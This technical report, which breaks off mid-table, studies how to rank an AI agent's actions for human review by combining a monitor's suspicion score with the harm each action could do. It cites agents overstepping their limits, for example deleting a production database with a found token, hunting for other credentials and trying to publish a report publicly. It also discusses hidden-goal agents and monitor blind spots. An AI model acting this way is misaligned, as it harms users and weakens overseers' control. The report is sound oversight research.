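# Weighting a monitor's suspicion of AI agent actions by how much harm each action could do

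## What a suspicion score tells a reviewer and what it leaves out

Stakes-weighted review is a way to choose which of an AI agent's actions a person should check. A second AI model scores how suspicious each action looks, and the people who run the agent combine that score with an estimate of how much damage the action could do. Some selection is necessary because agents can take thousands of actions in a day and reviewers have time to check very few of them. The usual starting point is the suspicion score alone, and the case for adding anything to it depends on what the score measures.

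### Agents, actions and monitors

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats the cycle until it finishes or needs a person's input. The model acts through tools, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by these tools, which let the model run code, call outside services or send messages to other agents.

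An action is one use of a tool, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a database query, a file edit or an email. Deciding where one action ends and the next begins takes some judgement, and without conventions for this a monitor would score fragments of actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check inside the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that treats a chain of linked commands as a single action. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check covers what the script does.

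Anthropic lists four causes of harmful actions: an agent oversteps what the user wanted while trying to help, it misjudges what a command will affect, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company reports no cases of the last kind in practice. Its incident log includes cases of overstepping, such as an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change a production database, the live system a business runs on. A reviewer can flag an action because it looks harmful or because nobody authorised it, without first determining the cause.

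The monitor is the model that assigns the suspicion score. It is a *trusted monitor* if its operators rely on it not to work against them. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the monitor is aligned and reliable, while the agent may have a hidden objective. Trust here refers to loyalty, so a trusted monitor can still be bad at its job. The six monitors in the paper's experiments are deliberately much weaker than the agent they watch.

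Operators accept a weaker model as a monitor mainly because they have more reason to trust it. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to supervise internal coding work when the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was its best model. Anthropic bases its trust in older models as evaluators mostly on dozens of hours of human review of their outputs, and to a lesser extent on their consistent behaviour in deployment. A new model lacks this record. Price also matters, because a monitor may have to read nearly everything an agent does.

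There is also evidence against letting an agent grade its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate identical actions, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes as the model's own earlier output. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be theirs. In one test on code, the chance that a working patch outscored a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it. The bias was weak when the prompt only stated who had written the code, and the fresh conversation was the unbiased baseline. So the finding supports using a separate monitoring call more strongly than using a different model. A developer with good reason to trust its newest model could sensibly use it as the monitor, and would probably miss less.

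### Scores, thresholds and budgets

A *suspicion score* is the number a monitor gives to show how likely an action is to be harmful or unauthorised, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores must be calibrated before they can be read as probabilities. Without calibration, a score of 60 need not mean that 60 in 100 actions with that score are harmful. Ben-Levi and colleagues score an agent's whole run rather than each action, but the same definitions apply.

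To act on scores, operators set a *threshold* and send whatever exceeds it to *review*, a closer check of a single action by a person or a stronger model, which may stop the action or undo it. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign actions that land above it, and *recall* is the share of harmful actions that do. (Some sources give the false-negative rate instead, which is one minus recall.) Lowering the threshold raises both. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore fix the false-positive rate first, by finding the score that only a chosen fraction α of benign runs exceed, and then look for the monitor with the best recall:

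maximise P(score > threshold | harmful), subject to P(score > threshold | benign) ≤ α

The check in Claude Code shows the trade-off in practice. Its first stage is a fast filter that, in Anthropic's tests, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reconsiders whatever the filter stops. With both stages running, the check stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. That 17% is about nine of the 52 real dangerous actions tested, so another sample of that size might well have given a noticeably different figure.

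Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces many false alarms when agents take many actions. Suppose, for illustration, that agents take a million actions in a week and 100 of them are harmful. The check would then stop about 4,000 benign actions and 83 harmful ones, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. In Claude Code, the agent usually just has to retry after a false alarm. If a person had to review every alarm, about 4,000 of those reviews would be of benign actions.

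The *review budget* is the number of reviews, or minutes of review, available in a period, and the published figures are small. According to Anthropic's February report, its supervising model raised about 10,000 flags a week on internal coding work. A second model screened out common false alarms, a third step summarised what was left, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, puts the number reaching manual review at about 50 a week. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this arrangement offline monitoring, in which reviewers examine actions the agent has already carried out, so they can repair damage but not prevent it.

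Asking people to review more actions is a limited solution, because each extra review seems to make the others a little less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the experimenters swapped in one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and the company was arguing for its automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. A specialist who receives only flagged cases would presumably do better. But neither the testers' low stakes nor the company's interest in the result explains much of the decline within a session.

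### Why reviewers take the highest scores first

When a reviewer has a small budget and a score for every action, the obvious policy is the *suspicion-only rule*. The reviewer starts with the highest suspicion score and works down until time runs out, regardless of how much harm each action could do. This is the same as setting the threshold at the score where the budget runs out. The goal is to catch as many harmful actions as possible for a given amount of reviewing.

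A result in statistics supports it. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a lemma about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are "this action is harmful" and "this action is benign". The key quantity is the likelihood ratio of a score *s*:

ℓ(s) = P(s | harmful) / P(s | benign)

A likelihood ratio of 75 means the score occurs 75 times as often among harmful actions as among benign ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, reviewing every action whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff gives the highest recall possible for a rule based on the score with the same false-positive rate. An invented week with 100,000 benign actions and 100 harmful ones shows why.

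| Suspicion score | Benign actions | Harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 70–89 | 400 | 30 | 75 |
| 40–69 | 4,500 | 25 | 5.6 |
| 0–39 | 95,000 | 15 | 0.16 |

A budget of 560 reviews covers the top two rows and catches 60 of the 100 harmful actions, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Moving 100 of those reviews from the second row to the third would lose about seven catches and gain about half of one. Every departure from the ranking is a swap of this kind, so none would increase the number of harmful actions caught.

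The lemma is about likelihood ratios, though, so ranking by a monitor's scores is only as good as ranking by likelihood ratio if the ratio never falls as the score rises. A monitor would break that condition if the actions it scored in the 70s were harmful more often than those it scored in the 90s, and reviewers who started with the highest scores would waste time. Calibration data can reveal this problem. Where the condition holds, the suspicion-only rule is the best possible use of the score for its goal.

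### Equal suspicion, unequal harm

That goal counts every harmful action equally. In the setup of Ben-Levi and colleagues, each run is labeled 0 or 1, with no record of how much harm it did, and recall is the fraction of runs labeled 1 that score above the threshold. Suppose the 60 harmful actions caught in the invented week were all nuisances that an engineer could reverse in a minute, and the 40 missed included one that wiped a customer database. Recall would be 60%, the same as if the database wipe had been caught and only nuisances had been missed.

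Suppose an agent assigned to repair a failing test overwrites a scratch file and reads the password to the production database. Neither action has anything to do with the test, and the monitor scores both at 60 because they are about equally out of place. A reviewer who has time for one more case and follows the suspicion-only rule has no reason to prefer either. Yet reading the password could lead to far more harm. Someone can restore or discard a scratch file, but whoever holds the password could copy, alter or delete whatever it opens, and changing the password afterwards would not recover data already taken.

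A suspicion score leaves out the action's *stakes*, written L, which is the expected loss if the action is harmful and nobody stops it. A large part of L is *blast radius*, the number of systems, people or records the action can affect. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions, it scored severity on a separate scale from 0 to 10, giving overwriting a scratch file as an example of a 0 and deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Using two scales let the company count the actions that were both serious and unrequested, which would have been hard to pick out from a single suspicion score.

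There is some evidence that combining judgements about danger and permission in one output hides useful information from a reviewer. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its check had let through, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. The classifier output only a decision to allow or block, so its correct judgement about the danger was not recorded. A separate record of stakes would have kept that judgement available to a reviewer.

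In practice, however, scores rarely measure likelihood alone. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe a higher score as a higher probability that a run should go to a human supervisor, and a sensible monitor would send up a questionable password read sooner than a questionable scratch-file edit. Such a score already accounts for stakes to some unknown degree, so weighting it by stakes counts part of the harm twice.

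The rest of this report uses four kinds of action as examples. The first is using a credential, which is a password, key or token that opens a system. The stakes depend on what it opens. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. The second is access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to its weights, and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

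The third kind, edits to security configuration, often does no immediate damage but can make later harm easier to do and harder to notice, as switching off logging does. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The fourth kind is irreversible effects outside the organisation, such as an email to a customer. In another case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

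Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context and the sample covers only one company's customers. It still suggests that a small share of actions accounts for a large part of the possible loss, and ranking actions by suspicion alone does not identify which ones they are.

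Under a *stakes-weighted rule*, an action with higher stakes needs less suspicion to be reviewed. The password read is therefore reviewed before the scratch-file edit when their scores are equal, and may be reviewed first even when its score is lower. The rule's designer has to decide how to estimate stakes, how to turn suspicion scores into probabilities, how heavily to weight stakes against probability, how to handle an agent that knows the weights, and how to tell whether the rule prevents more loss than ranking by suspicion alone.

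## Deriving the priority rule from expected harm

The best way to choose which actions to review depends on what each review achieves and how much reviewing the budget allows. An action has probability p of causing harm and stakes L, the size of the loss if it does. A review has probability d of preventing that loss and uses an amount c of the review budget, usually easiest to count in minutes of a reviewer's time. The derivation treats p as a true probability, so the monitor's score must be calibrated.

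### What one review is worth

If nobody reviews an action, its expected loss is pL. With a review, the loss still occurs when the action is harmful and the review fails to prevent it, so the expected loss is p(1 − d)L. The review averts the difference:

pL − p(1 − d)L = pdL

An action with a 2% chance of being harmful and stakes of 1,000 has an expected loss of 20. A review that prevents such losses 80% of the time reduces that expected loss by 16. L can be measured in dollars or any other unit, as long as a loss of 1,000 is a thousand times as bad as a loss of 1.

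The product pL is a common definition of risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, defines an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The factor d is easier to overlook, but an experiment on chatbot answers suggests it can matter a good deal. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked answers for human checking by the product of risk of error, chance of correction and severity, and compared this with ranking by risk alone. Their test set had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Under both rankings, nearly every reviewed answer was wrong. But about 102 of the answers reviewed under the full product were errors with a clear correction, compared with about 43 under risk alone.

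The researchers planted these errors and assigned each type its chance of correction, so the difference may be larger or smaller in real work. Ranking by the full product also left more of the severe error unreviewed than ranking by risk alone, because the most serious types of error were among the hardest to correct. The same trade-off is likely with agents whenever the most damaging actions are also the hardest to stop or undo.

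### Spending a fixed budget

Reviews compete for the same minutes, so the useful figure is the loss averted per unit of cost:

priority = pdL / c

Reviewers should work down a list ranked by this ratio. The swap argument for ranking by suspicion applies here too, because any departure from this order replaces a more valuable minute of review with a less valuable one. This is an example of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a container of fixed capacity with the most valuable mix of materials. George Dantzig published the solution in 1957, which is to add materials in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the container is full.

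The word "fractional" matters because half a review rarely gives half the benefit. Park and colleagues point out that ranking by the ratio is only an approximation when reviews must be done whole. Suppose an hour remains, and the candidates are a ten-minute review worth 20 units and a sixty-minute review worth 90. The shorter review has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves too little time for the longer one. The shortfall is at most the value of the first review that does not fit, so it is usually small when a budget covers many short reviews, but it could be serious for a team that has time for only three long investigations a week.

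Reviewers may not know how many cases they will get through. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that this uncertainty does not change the order when every case takes the same effort. The case with the highest expected payoff should still come first, because reviewers are most likely to reach the first case on the list.

This derivation assumes that losses add up, so that the value of one review does not depend on what else the agents have done. That assumption can fail badly. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports tests in which checks on individual actions approved every one of them, yet the agents together exceeded their limit on irreversible exposure by a factor of up to 48. The paper's remedy is a running total of exposure that the system updates before each action takes effect, blocking any action that would put the fleet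 of agents over the limit. A priority rule has no such cap, so an operator who worries about accumulation would need to add one or raise L as exposure builds up.

### The price of review

Further down the ranked list, each minute of review averts less. The value per minute at the point where the budget runs out is the *price of review*, k. An action deserves review when its priority exceeds k, and rearranging pdL/c > k gives the suspicion it needs:

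p > kc / (dL)

Economists call k a shadow price. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which uses a shadow price to limit how much a model reasons, describes it as the penalty a rule places on using one more unit of the budget. A larger review budget lowers k, which lowers the threshold for reviewing each action.

The threshold is a case of a more general result in Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a paper on classifying things when some mistakes cost more than others. Elkan's method is to write down the cost of each decision in each state of the world and choose the decision with the lower expected cost. With reviewers' time converted into units of loss at the price k, the costs are:

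| | Action is harmful | Action is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Review | kc + (1 − d)L | kc |
| No review | L | 0 |

Reviewing a benign action wastes kc, while reviewing a harmful one saves a net dL − kc. By Elkan's result, the threshold is the waste divided by the sum of the waste and the saving, so here it is kc / (kc + dL − kc) = kc/(dL).

Elkan also warns about an easy mistake in such a table: entering zero for a harmful action that a review catches, on the grounds that the team made the right decision. The reviewer has spent the time either way. With perfect reviews, this error changes the bar to kc/(kc + L). The difference is negligible when the stakes, L, are high. But if an action's stakes only equal the burden of reviewing it, kc, the bar becomes 50% when it should be 100%.

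The same threshold applies when the agent itself decides whether to involve a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent with well-calibrated confidence should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's labour divided by the cost of the error. This ratio equals kc/L when the person always gets the answer right.

Since L is in the denominator, multiplying the stakes by 1,000 divides the review threshold by 1,000. If an action with stakes of 1 needs a 10% probability of harm to justify review, one with stakes of 1,000 needs only 0.01%. When the stakes are low enough, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the action is not worth reviewing even if it is certainly harmful. Lee, Fan and colleagues reach this conclusion about simple probes of a computer network in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. They put the damage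 at 2 and the cost of responding at 5, and recommend only logging the event.

The thousandfold relation holds only while c and d stay the same. Elkan's example of a bank approving card payments shows how it can fail. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings the bank a benefit of $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2.1%. The threshold barely falls for larger payments, because the income the bank gives up by refusing a legitimate payment also grows with its size. Reviews of agents could behave similarly if delaying a major software release does far more harm than delaying a file edit.

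Knowing k also helps when reviewers must decide on each action before the agent proceeds and so cannot wait for the day's full list. Operators can carry over k from recent days and review whatever exceeds it, raising k when a backlog forms and lowering it when reviewers are idle. Hugh Everett's 1963 paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* supports this use of k even when reviews are indivisible. No other set of reviews requiring the same total effort does better than the set k selects, though there may be no value of k that uses up a given review budget exactly.

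### A day of 10,000 actions

The suspicion-only rule is the special case in which dL/c is the same for every action. The ratio pdL/c then varies only with p, so ranking by priority is the same as ranking by suspicion. Anyone who uses the suspicion-only rule to limit losses is therefore assuming that the stakes, the chance that review prevents harm and the resources needed for review either do not vary or cancel out.

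A hypothetical day shows how much harm this assumption can lead to. Agents take 10,000 actions, and reviewers have time to check 100. Of the 10,000 actions, 9,000 are routine with stakes of 1, 900 are sensitive with stakes of 30, and 100 are critical with stakes of 1,000. Suspicion has the same distribution in every class: 1% of actions have a 2% probability of harm, 9% have 0.2%, and 90% have 0.01%. Every review takes the same time and always prevents the loss, so priority is pL.

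| Class | Probability of harm | Actions | Loss averted per review (pL) | Reviews, suspicion-only | Reviews, ranked by pL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2% | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical | 0.2% | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Sensitive | 2% | 9 | 0.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Critical | 0.01% | 90 | 0.1 | 0 | 81 |
| Sensitive | 0.2% | 81 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 2% | 90 | 0.02 | 90 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 0.01% | 810 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
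| Routine | 0.2% | 810 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 0.01% | 8,100 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected loss averted, of 63.9** | | | | **27.2 (43%)** | **51.5 (81%)** |
| **Harmful actions caught, of 4.7** | | | | **2.0** | **0.23** |

Ranking by pL averts nearly twice as much expected loss as ranking by suspicion alone, but catches about a ninth as many harmful actions. This is because critical actions make up only 1% of the harmful actions but 74% of the expected loss, while routine actions make up about 90% of the harmful actions but less than 7% of the loss. The suspicion-only rule selects the most suspicious 1% of each class, so it catches 43% of the harmful actions in each class and averts 43% of the loss. Ranking by pL selects no routine actions and catches 98% of the harmful critical ones. The harmful actions it catches would have caused an average loss of 228 units each, compared with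 about 14 under the suspicion-only rule.

The last review has a value of 0.1 units, so that is the threshold for review. To meet it, an action needs a probability of harm of at least 10% if it is routine, 0.33% if it is sensitive and 0.01% if it is critical. No action that day has a probability of harm above 2%, so no routine action is reviewed.

The ranking by pL gets most of its advantage from a few reviews. Its first five avert 28 units, slightly more than all 100 reviews under the suspicion-only rule. The suspicion-only rule would need roughly 1,000 reviews to match the pL ranking's full 51.5 units. The pL ranking's last 81 reviews go to critical actions that look almost entirely innocent. These reviews avert an expected 8.1 units a day but would find a harmful action only about once every four months.

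Some operators could reasonably prefer the suspicion-only rule. A team that wants to learn how its agents misbehave, or to collect examples for improving the monitor, would get about 60 cases a month under that rule instead of about seven. If an agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, the team could learn as much from a small act of sabotage as from a large one. Strictly, an operator who believes this has set L too low for the small act, since missing it also means missing the warning. Frequent catches may also help reviewers stay alert, though that depends on how real reviewers perform. A team with little confidence in its estimates of stakes may not want those estimates to determine almost every review.

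Tax authorities face a similar choice of goals. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judged one of its systems mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any adjustment to the tax return. In a pilot of a new scoring model, the IRS instead measured performance by the revenue gained. A supervisor who judged reviewers of AI agents by their no-change rate would favour the suspicion-only rule, because 98% of its reviews in the example find nothing harmful, compared with 99.8% under the ranking by pL.

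An operator could also combine the two rules. In the example, the first 19 reviews in the ranking by pL avert 43.4 units of loss. If the remaining 81 went to the most suspicious routine actions, the day's reviews would avert 45.0 units and catch 1.8 harmful actions. That is about an eighth less loss averted than with the full ranking by pL, but over 90% as many harmful actions caught as with the suspicion-only rule. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but averting loss and catching harmful actions may conflict much less than the table suggests.

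### When the gain is large and when it vanishes

Taking logarithms makes it easier to see how much weighting by stakes can change:

log priority = log p + log L + log d − log c

If L varies over a much narrower range than p, p determines most of the order. If the stakes in the example were 1, 3 and 9, the highest-stakes action with a 0.2% probability of harm would have an expected harm of 0.018 units, less than the 0.02 units of a routine action at 2%. Both rules would choose the same 100 actions, and the gain would be zero. Stakes of 1, 30 and 1,000 change the order because they vary over a wider range than the probabilities do.

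Compressed severity scales are therefore a poor source for L. When Anthropic had Claude score the risk of agents' tool calls from 1 to 10, hidden backdoors for stealing access keys averaged 6.0 and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. These scores suit Anthropic's purpose, which was to describe how people use agents. But as values of L, they would imply that a stolen key does only three and a half times as much harm as a faulty reminder, and the ranking would depend mostly on suspicion.

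The gain also depends on how stakes and suspicion are related. If the 100 critical actions were also the 100 most suspicious, both rules would select exactly those actions for review. A monitor that already raises its scores for dangerous actions could come close to this. The example assumes that stakes and suspicion are unrelated, which makes the possible gain large. It would be even larger if high-stakes actions tended to look less suspicious than others, perhaps because agents handle them through well-established procedures.

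The size of the budget matters as well:

| Reviews a day | Loss averted, suspicion-only | Loss averted, ranked by pL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 (4%) | 38.0 (59%) |
| 100 | 27.2 (43%) | 51.5 (81%) |
| 1,000 | 51.7 (81%) | 61.2 (96%) |
| 10,000 | 63.9 (100%) | 63.9 (100%) |

With ten reviews, weighting by stakes multiplies the loss averted by fourteen. With enough reviews for every action, the order makes no difference.

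Tax audits offer the clearest real evidence that the gain can be large. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used IRS records from about 72,000 tax returns. The returns were audited at random, so the records include underpayment by people no one suspected. They trained one model to predict whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and a second model of the same type to predict the amount. With the same number of audits, ranking by expected amount would have recovered an estimated $10.22 billion a year, compared with $3.05 billion for ranking by probability. It would also have raised the share of audits that found nothing from 3.5% to 23.3%, the same tradeoff as in the 10,000-action example.

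Their results also suggest that a more accurate suspicion score doesn't make up for leaving out stakes. A simpler model, closer to what the IRS had traditionally used, was worse at identifying people who had underpaid, and 12.8% of its audits found nothing. Yet it would have recovered $6.07 billion, twice as much as the more accurate classifier. The more accurate classifier concentrated on lower- and middle-income taxpayers, possibly because mistakes on their returns were easier to predict. If developers trained a monitor only to tell harmful actions from benign ones, it could likewise concentrate on common, minor harms and become very good at spotting them.

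Vanderschueren and colleagues found a smaller gain across 14 datasets from lending, marketing, customer retention and fraud detection. On average, a ranking model trained on payoffs scored 0.359 on their measure of expected profit, against 0.247 for a similar model trained only on whether each case succeeded. The model trained on payoffs had lower precision (the share of selected cases that succeeded), at 0.609 against 0.656.

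Costs can cancel much of the gain, though. In the IRS study, the audits chosen by expected amount cost about six times as much as those chosen by probability, because high earners' returns take longer to examine. Black and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of $125 million. When they ranked returns without considering the cost of each audit, choosing by amount recovered $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from choosing by probability. When they divided each score by the audit's cost, choosing by amount recovered $21.1 billion and choosing by probability recovered $19.0 billion. Dividing by cost increased the recovery far more than including the amount did, which added only 11%.

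An operator who multiplies suspicion by stakes but ignores review time could do worse than one who uses suspicion alone. If checking a change to production infrastructure takes an hour and checking a file edit takes a minute, reviewing the infrastructure change must have sixty times the expected benefit to be equally worthwhile. If review time rose in exact proportion to stakes, L/c, the ratio of stakes to review time, would be constant, and weighting by it would be no better than using suspicion alone. The effort a review takes also depends partly on how it is done. Audits of low earners were cheap partly because the IRS chose to conduct them by post, and ranking by return per dollar directed the audits almost exclusively at those taxpayers. Similarly, better tools could shorten reviews of critical actions, which might change the ranking as much as better estimates of their stakes would.

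### Reviews that come after the harm

The example assumed d = 1, which requires the review to happen before the loss and the reviewer to recognise the danger. In general, d is the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful action, multiplied by the share of the loss that someone can still avoid. That share falls with time. If an agent reads a production password at 10:00 and uses it at 10:05, a reviewer who steps in at 10:01 can change the password and prevent nearly all the harm. A review the next day may recover very little.

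Lee and colleagues built this decline into their model of responses to network attacks. When a system correctly identifies an attack and responds, the operator still bears a fraction of the damage, between 0 and 1, that depends on how far the attack has progressed. The factor d is one minus that fraction, assuming the response prevents all the remaining damage. The ranking in a review queue should use the value of d expected when a reviewer reaches each action, and actions whose harm is still unfolding may need to go first.

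For many agent actions, the avoidable share drops as soon as the action takes effect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, grades types of action from 0 (no lasting effect) to 1 (fully irreversible). Editing a file under version control, which keeps earlier copies, gets 0.10. Deleting something with a way to restore it gets 0.70, sending an external message 0.80, and permanent deletion 1.00. These grades are unmeasured defaults for an insurer to adjust, but subtracting each from 1 gives a rough ceiling on d for a late review. That ceiling is 0.9 for the file edit, 0.2 for the message, and 0 for the permanent deletion.

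Such grades can be too optimistic when they are based only on the command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a published release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data someone has already copied. An estimate of d should therefore account for whether a reviewer can undo the consequences.

When reviews are late, irreversibility has opposing effects on an action's priority. It tends to raise L, because nobody can repair the damage later, and it lowers d for the same reason. Suppose that in the 10,000-action day a late review could recover only a fifth of the loss on critical actions but all of it on the others. The best ranking, by pdL, would avert 17.9 units instead of 51.5. It would replace the 81 least suspicious critical actions with sensitive ones. Continuing to rank by pL would avert 14.6 units, and ranking by suspicion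 alone would avert 11.2.

The rule correctly ranks an unrecoverable action low in a queue of late reviews, since the reviewer can prevent more harm elsewhere, but the low rank does not mean the action is safe. Reviewing it before it takes effect would avert an additional pL(d_before − d_after), which is largest for suspicious, high-stakes actions that nobody can undo. Doing this for the critical actions in the example would restore the missing 33.6 units a day, provided the extra delay to the agents did not raise c too much.

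## Scoring what an action could do

The priority rule needs a value of L for every action before anyone knows whether the action is harmful. The person or program that assigns L should ignore whether the user wanted the action, because that belongs in the suspicion score.

Some published harm scales mix harm with permission. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five tiers and puts every call that the task requires in the lowest one, whatever the call does. This suits the paper's purpose of measuring how much unneeded access a security system leaves open, but it would be a mistake in a review queue. A transfer of $50,000 has high stakes even if the user asked for it. The request lowers p because it makes the transfer less likely to be harmful, and an operator who also lowered L would count the permission twice.

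### Four properties that determine the stakes

The severity of a harmful action depends mostly on privilege, irreversibility, asset sensitivity and reach beyond the user. Each factor has a question that a grader can answer from the action and its environment, without guessing at the agent's motives.

*Privilege* is the power that an action uses or creates. To grade it, a grader asks what someone could do with this access and whether the action gives it to anyone new. The answer depends on what a credential opens, which may be far more than its purpose suggests. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* describes an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent found a token that the company had created for adding and removing web domains, and used it to delete the production database. Abdelwahab explains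 in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, that Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. The token the agent found covered the whole account. A grader that relied on the token's purpose would have given it a low grade for privilege, when its scope warranted the highest.

*Irreversibility* is the extent to which nobody can undo an action's effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a true undo in *Can You Undo It?* A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. The test is therefore whether the operator could put everything back from a saved copy before anyone outside has seen or used the change. Deleting a database fails the second condition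 if only the hosting company can restore the backup. Leaking model weights fails the third, however many copies the developer has kept.

Waghmare and Sufi place three classes between "no effect" and "irreversible": changes the agent's operator can reverse exactly, changes the operator can compensate for at a known cost, and changes that a person or an outside process must repair. They also found that undoing a change can itself do damage. In eight tests, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text each time, but also erased the other person's work. An action can therefore become less reversible as people build on the changed version.

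*Asset sensitivity* is how much harm would follow if the data or system involved were exposed, corrupted or made unavailable. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) splits this into how vulnerable the affected party is and how much else depends on the asset. By these measures, operational logs are less sensitive than health records, and a personal draft is less sensitive than an email template that a whole company uses. An organisation can grade its databases, credentials and repositories once and reuse the grades for every action that touches them.

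*Reach beyond the user* is the part of the blast radius that falls on others. The test question is who else the action would affect, how many there are, and whether any are outside the organisation. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of computing on a shared cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The same kind of command aimed at one of the user's own processes would have had almost no reach.

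Shang and colleagues also treat oversight, the chance to intercept an action before it takes effect, as part of risk. Oversight should stay out of L because L already assumes that nobody intervenes. Their results suggest that oversight matters more to the probability of harm. When they removed oversight from scenarios that agents had handled safely, the agents acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. When they increased the number of people or things affected, the agents acted unsafely in only 14 of 78.

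### Low and high instances of each kind of action

The table gives grades for a low and a high example of each of the four kinds of action. The grades are illustrative, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Privilege | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a token for a disposable test database | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Log in to the production cloud account with a root credential | High | Low | High | High |
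| Load the newest model's weights inside the secured cluster | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Copy those weights to an outside server | High | High | High | High |
| Open a network port on a disposable test machine | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Switch off audit logging in production | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Email one customer the time of a meeting | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Publish a confidential report on a public site | Low | High | High | High |

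Loading the weights and copying them out involve the same asset, so they get the same grade for sensitivity and differ only in the other three grades. Turning off audit logging gets a medium grade for irreversibility because an engineer can switch it back on in a minute but cannot recover the records missed in the meantime.

The root login is harder to grade because it does no harm by itself, but the agent could do harm with it later. How much of that later loss to assign to the login depends on whether anyone will check the commands that follow. If the monitor scores each command before it runs, it should assign most of the loss to those commands. If the agent could send the credential somewhere the monitor cannot see, obtaining the credential may be the last action anyone can block, so the monitor should assign the whole loss to that action.

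The customer email is as irreversible as the published report, since nobody can make the recipient forget it, but it could do very little harm. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity. A rule that graded each action by its worst property would give the email and the report the same grade, and routine emails could then fill the review queue because agents can send so many of them.

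### A severity scale and its test

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, turned three of these properties into a scale with seven levels and tested it on recorded agent runs.

| Level | Worst outcome of the run |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harm: the agent refused, or did only the user's task |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
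| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | An expansion of privilege, such as granting access or obtaining a token |
| L6 | A chain of completed harmful actions that escalates from step to step |

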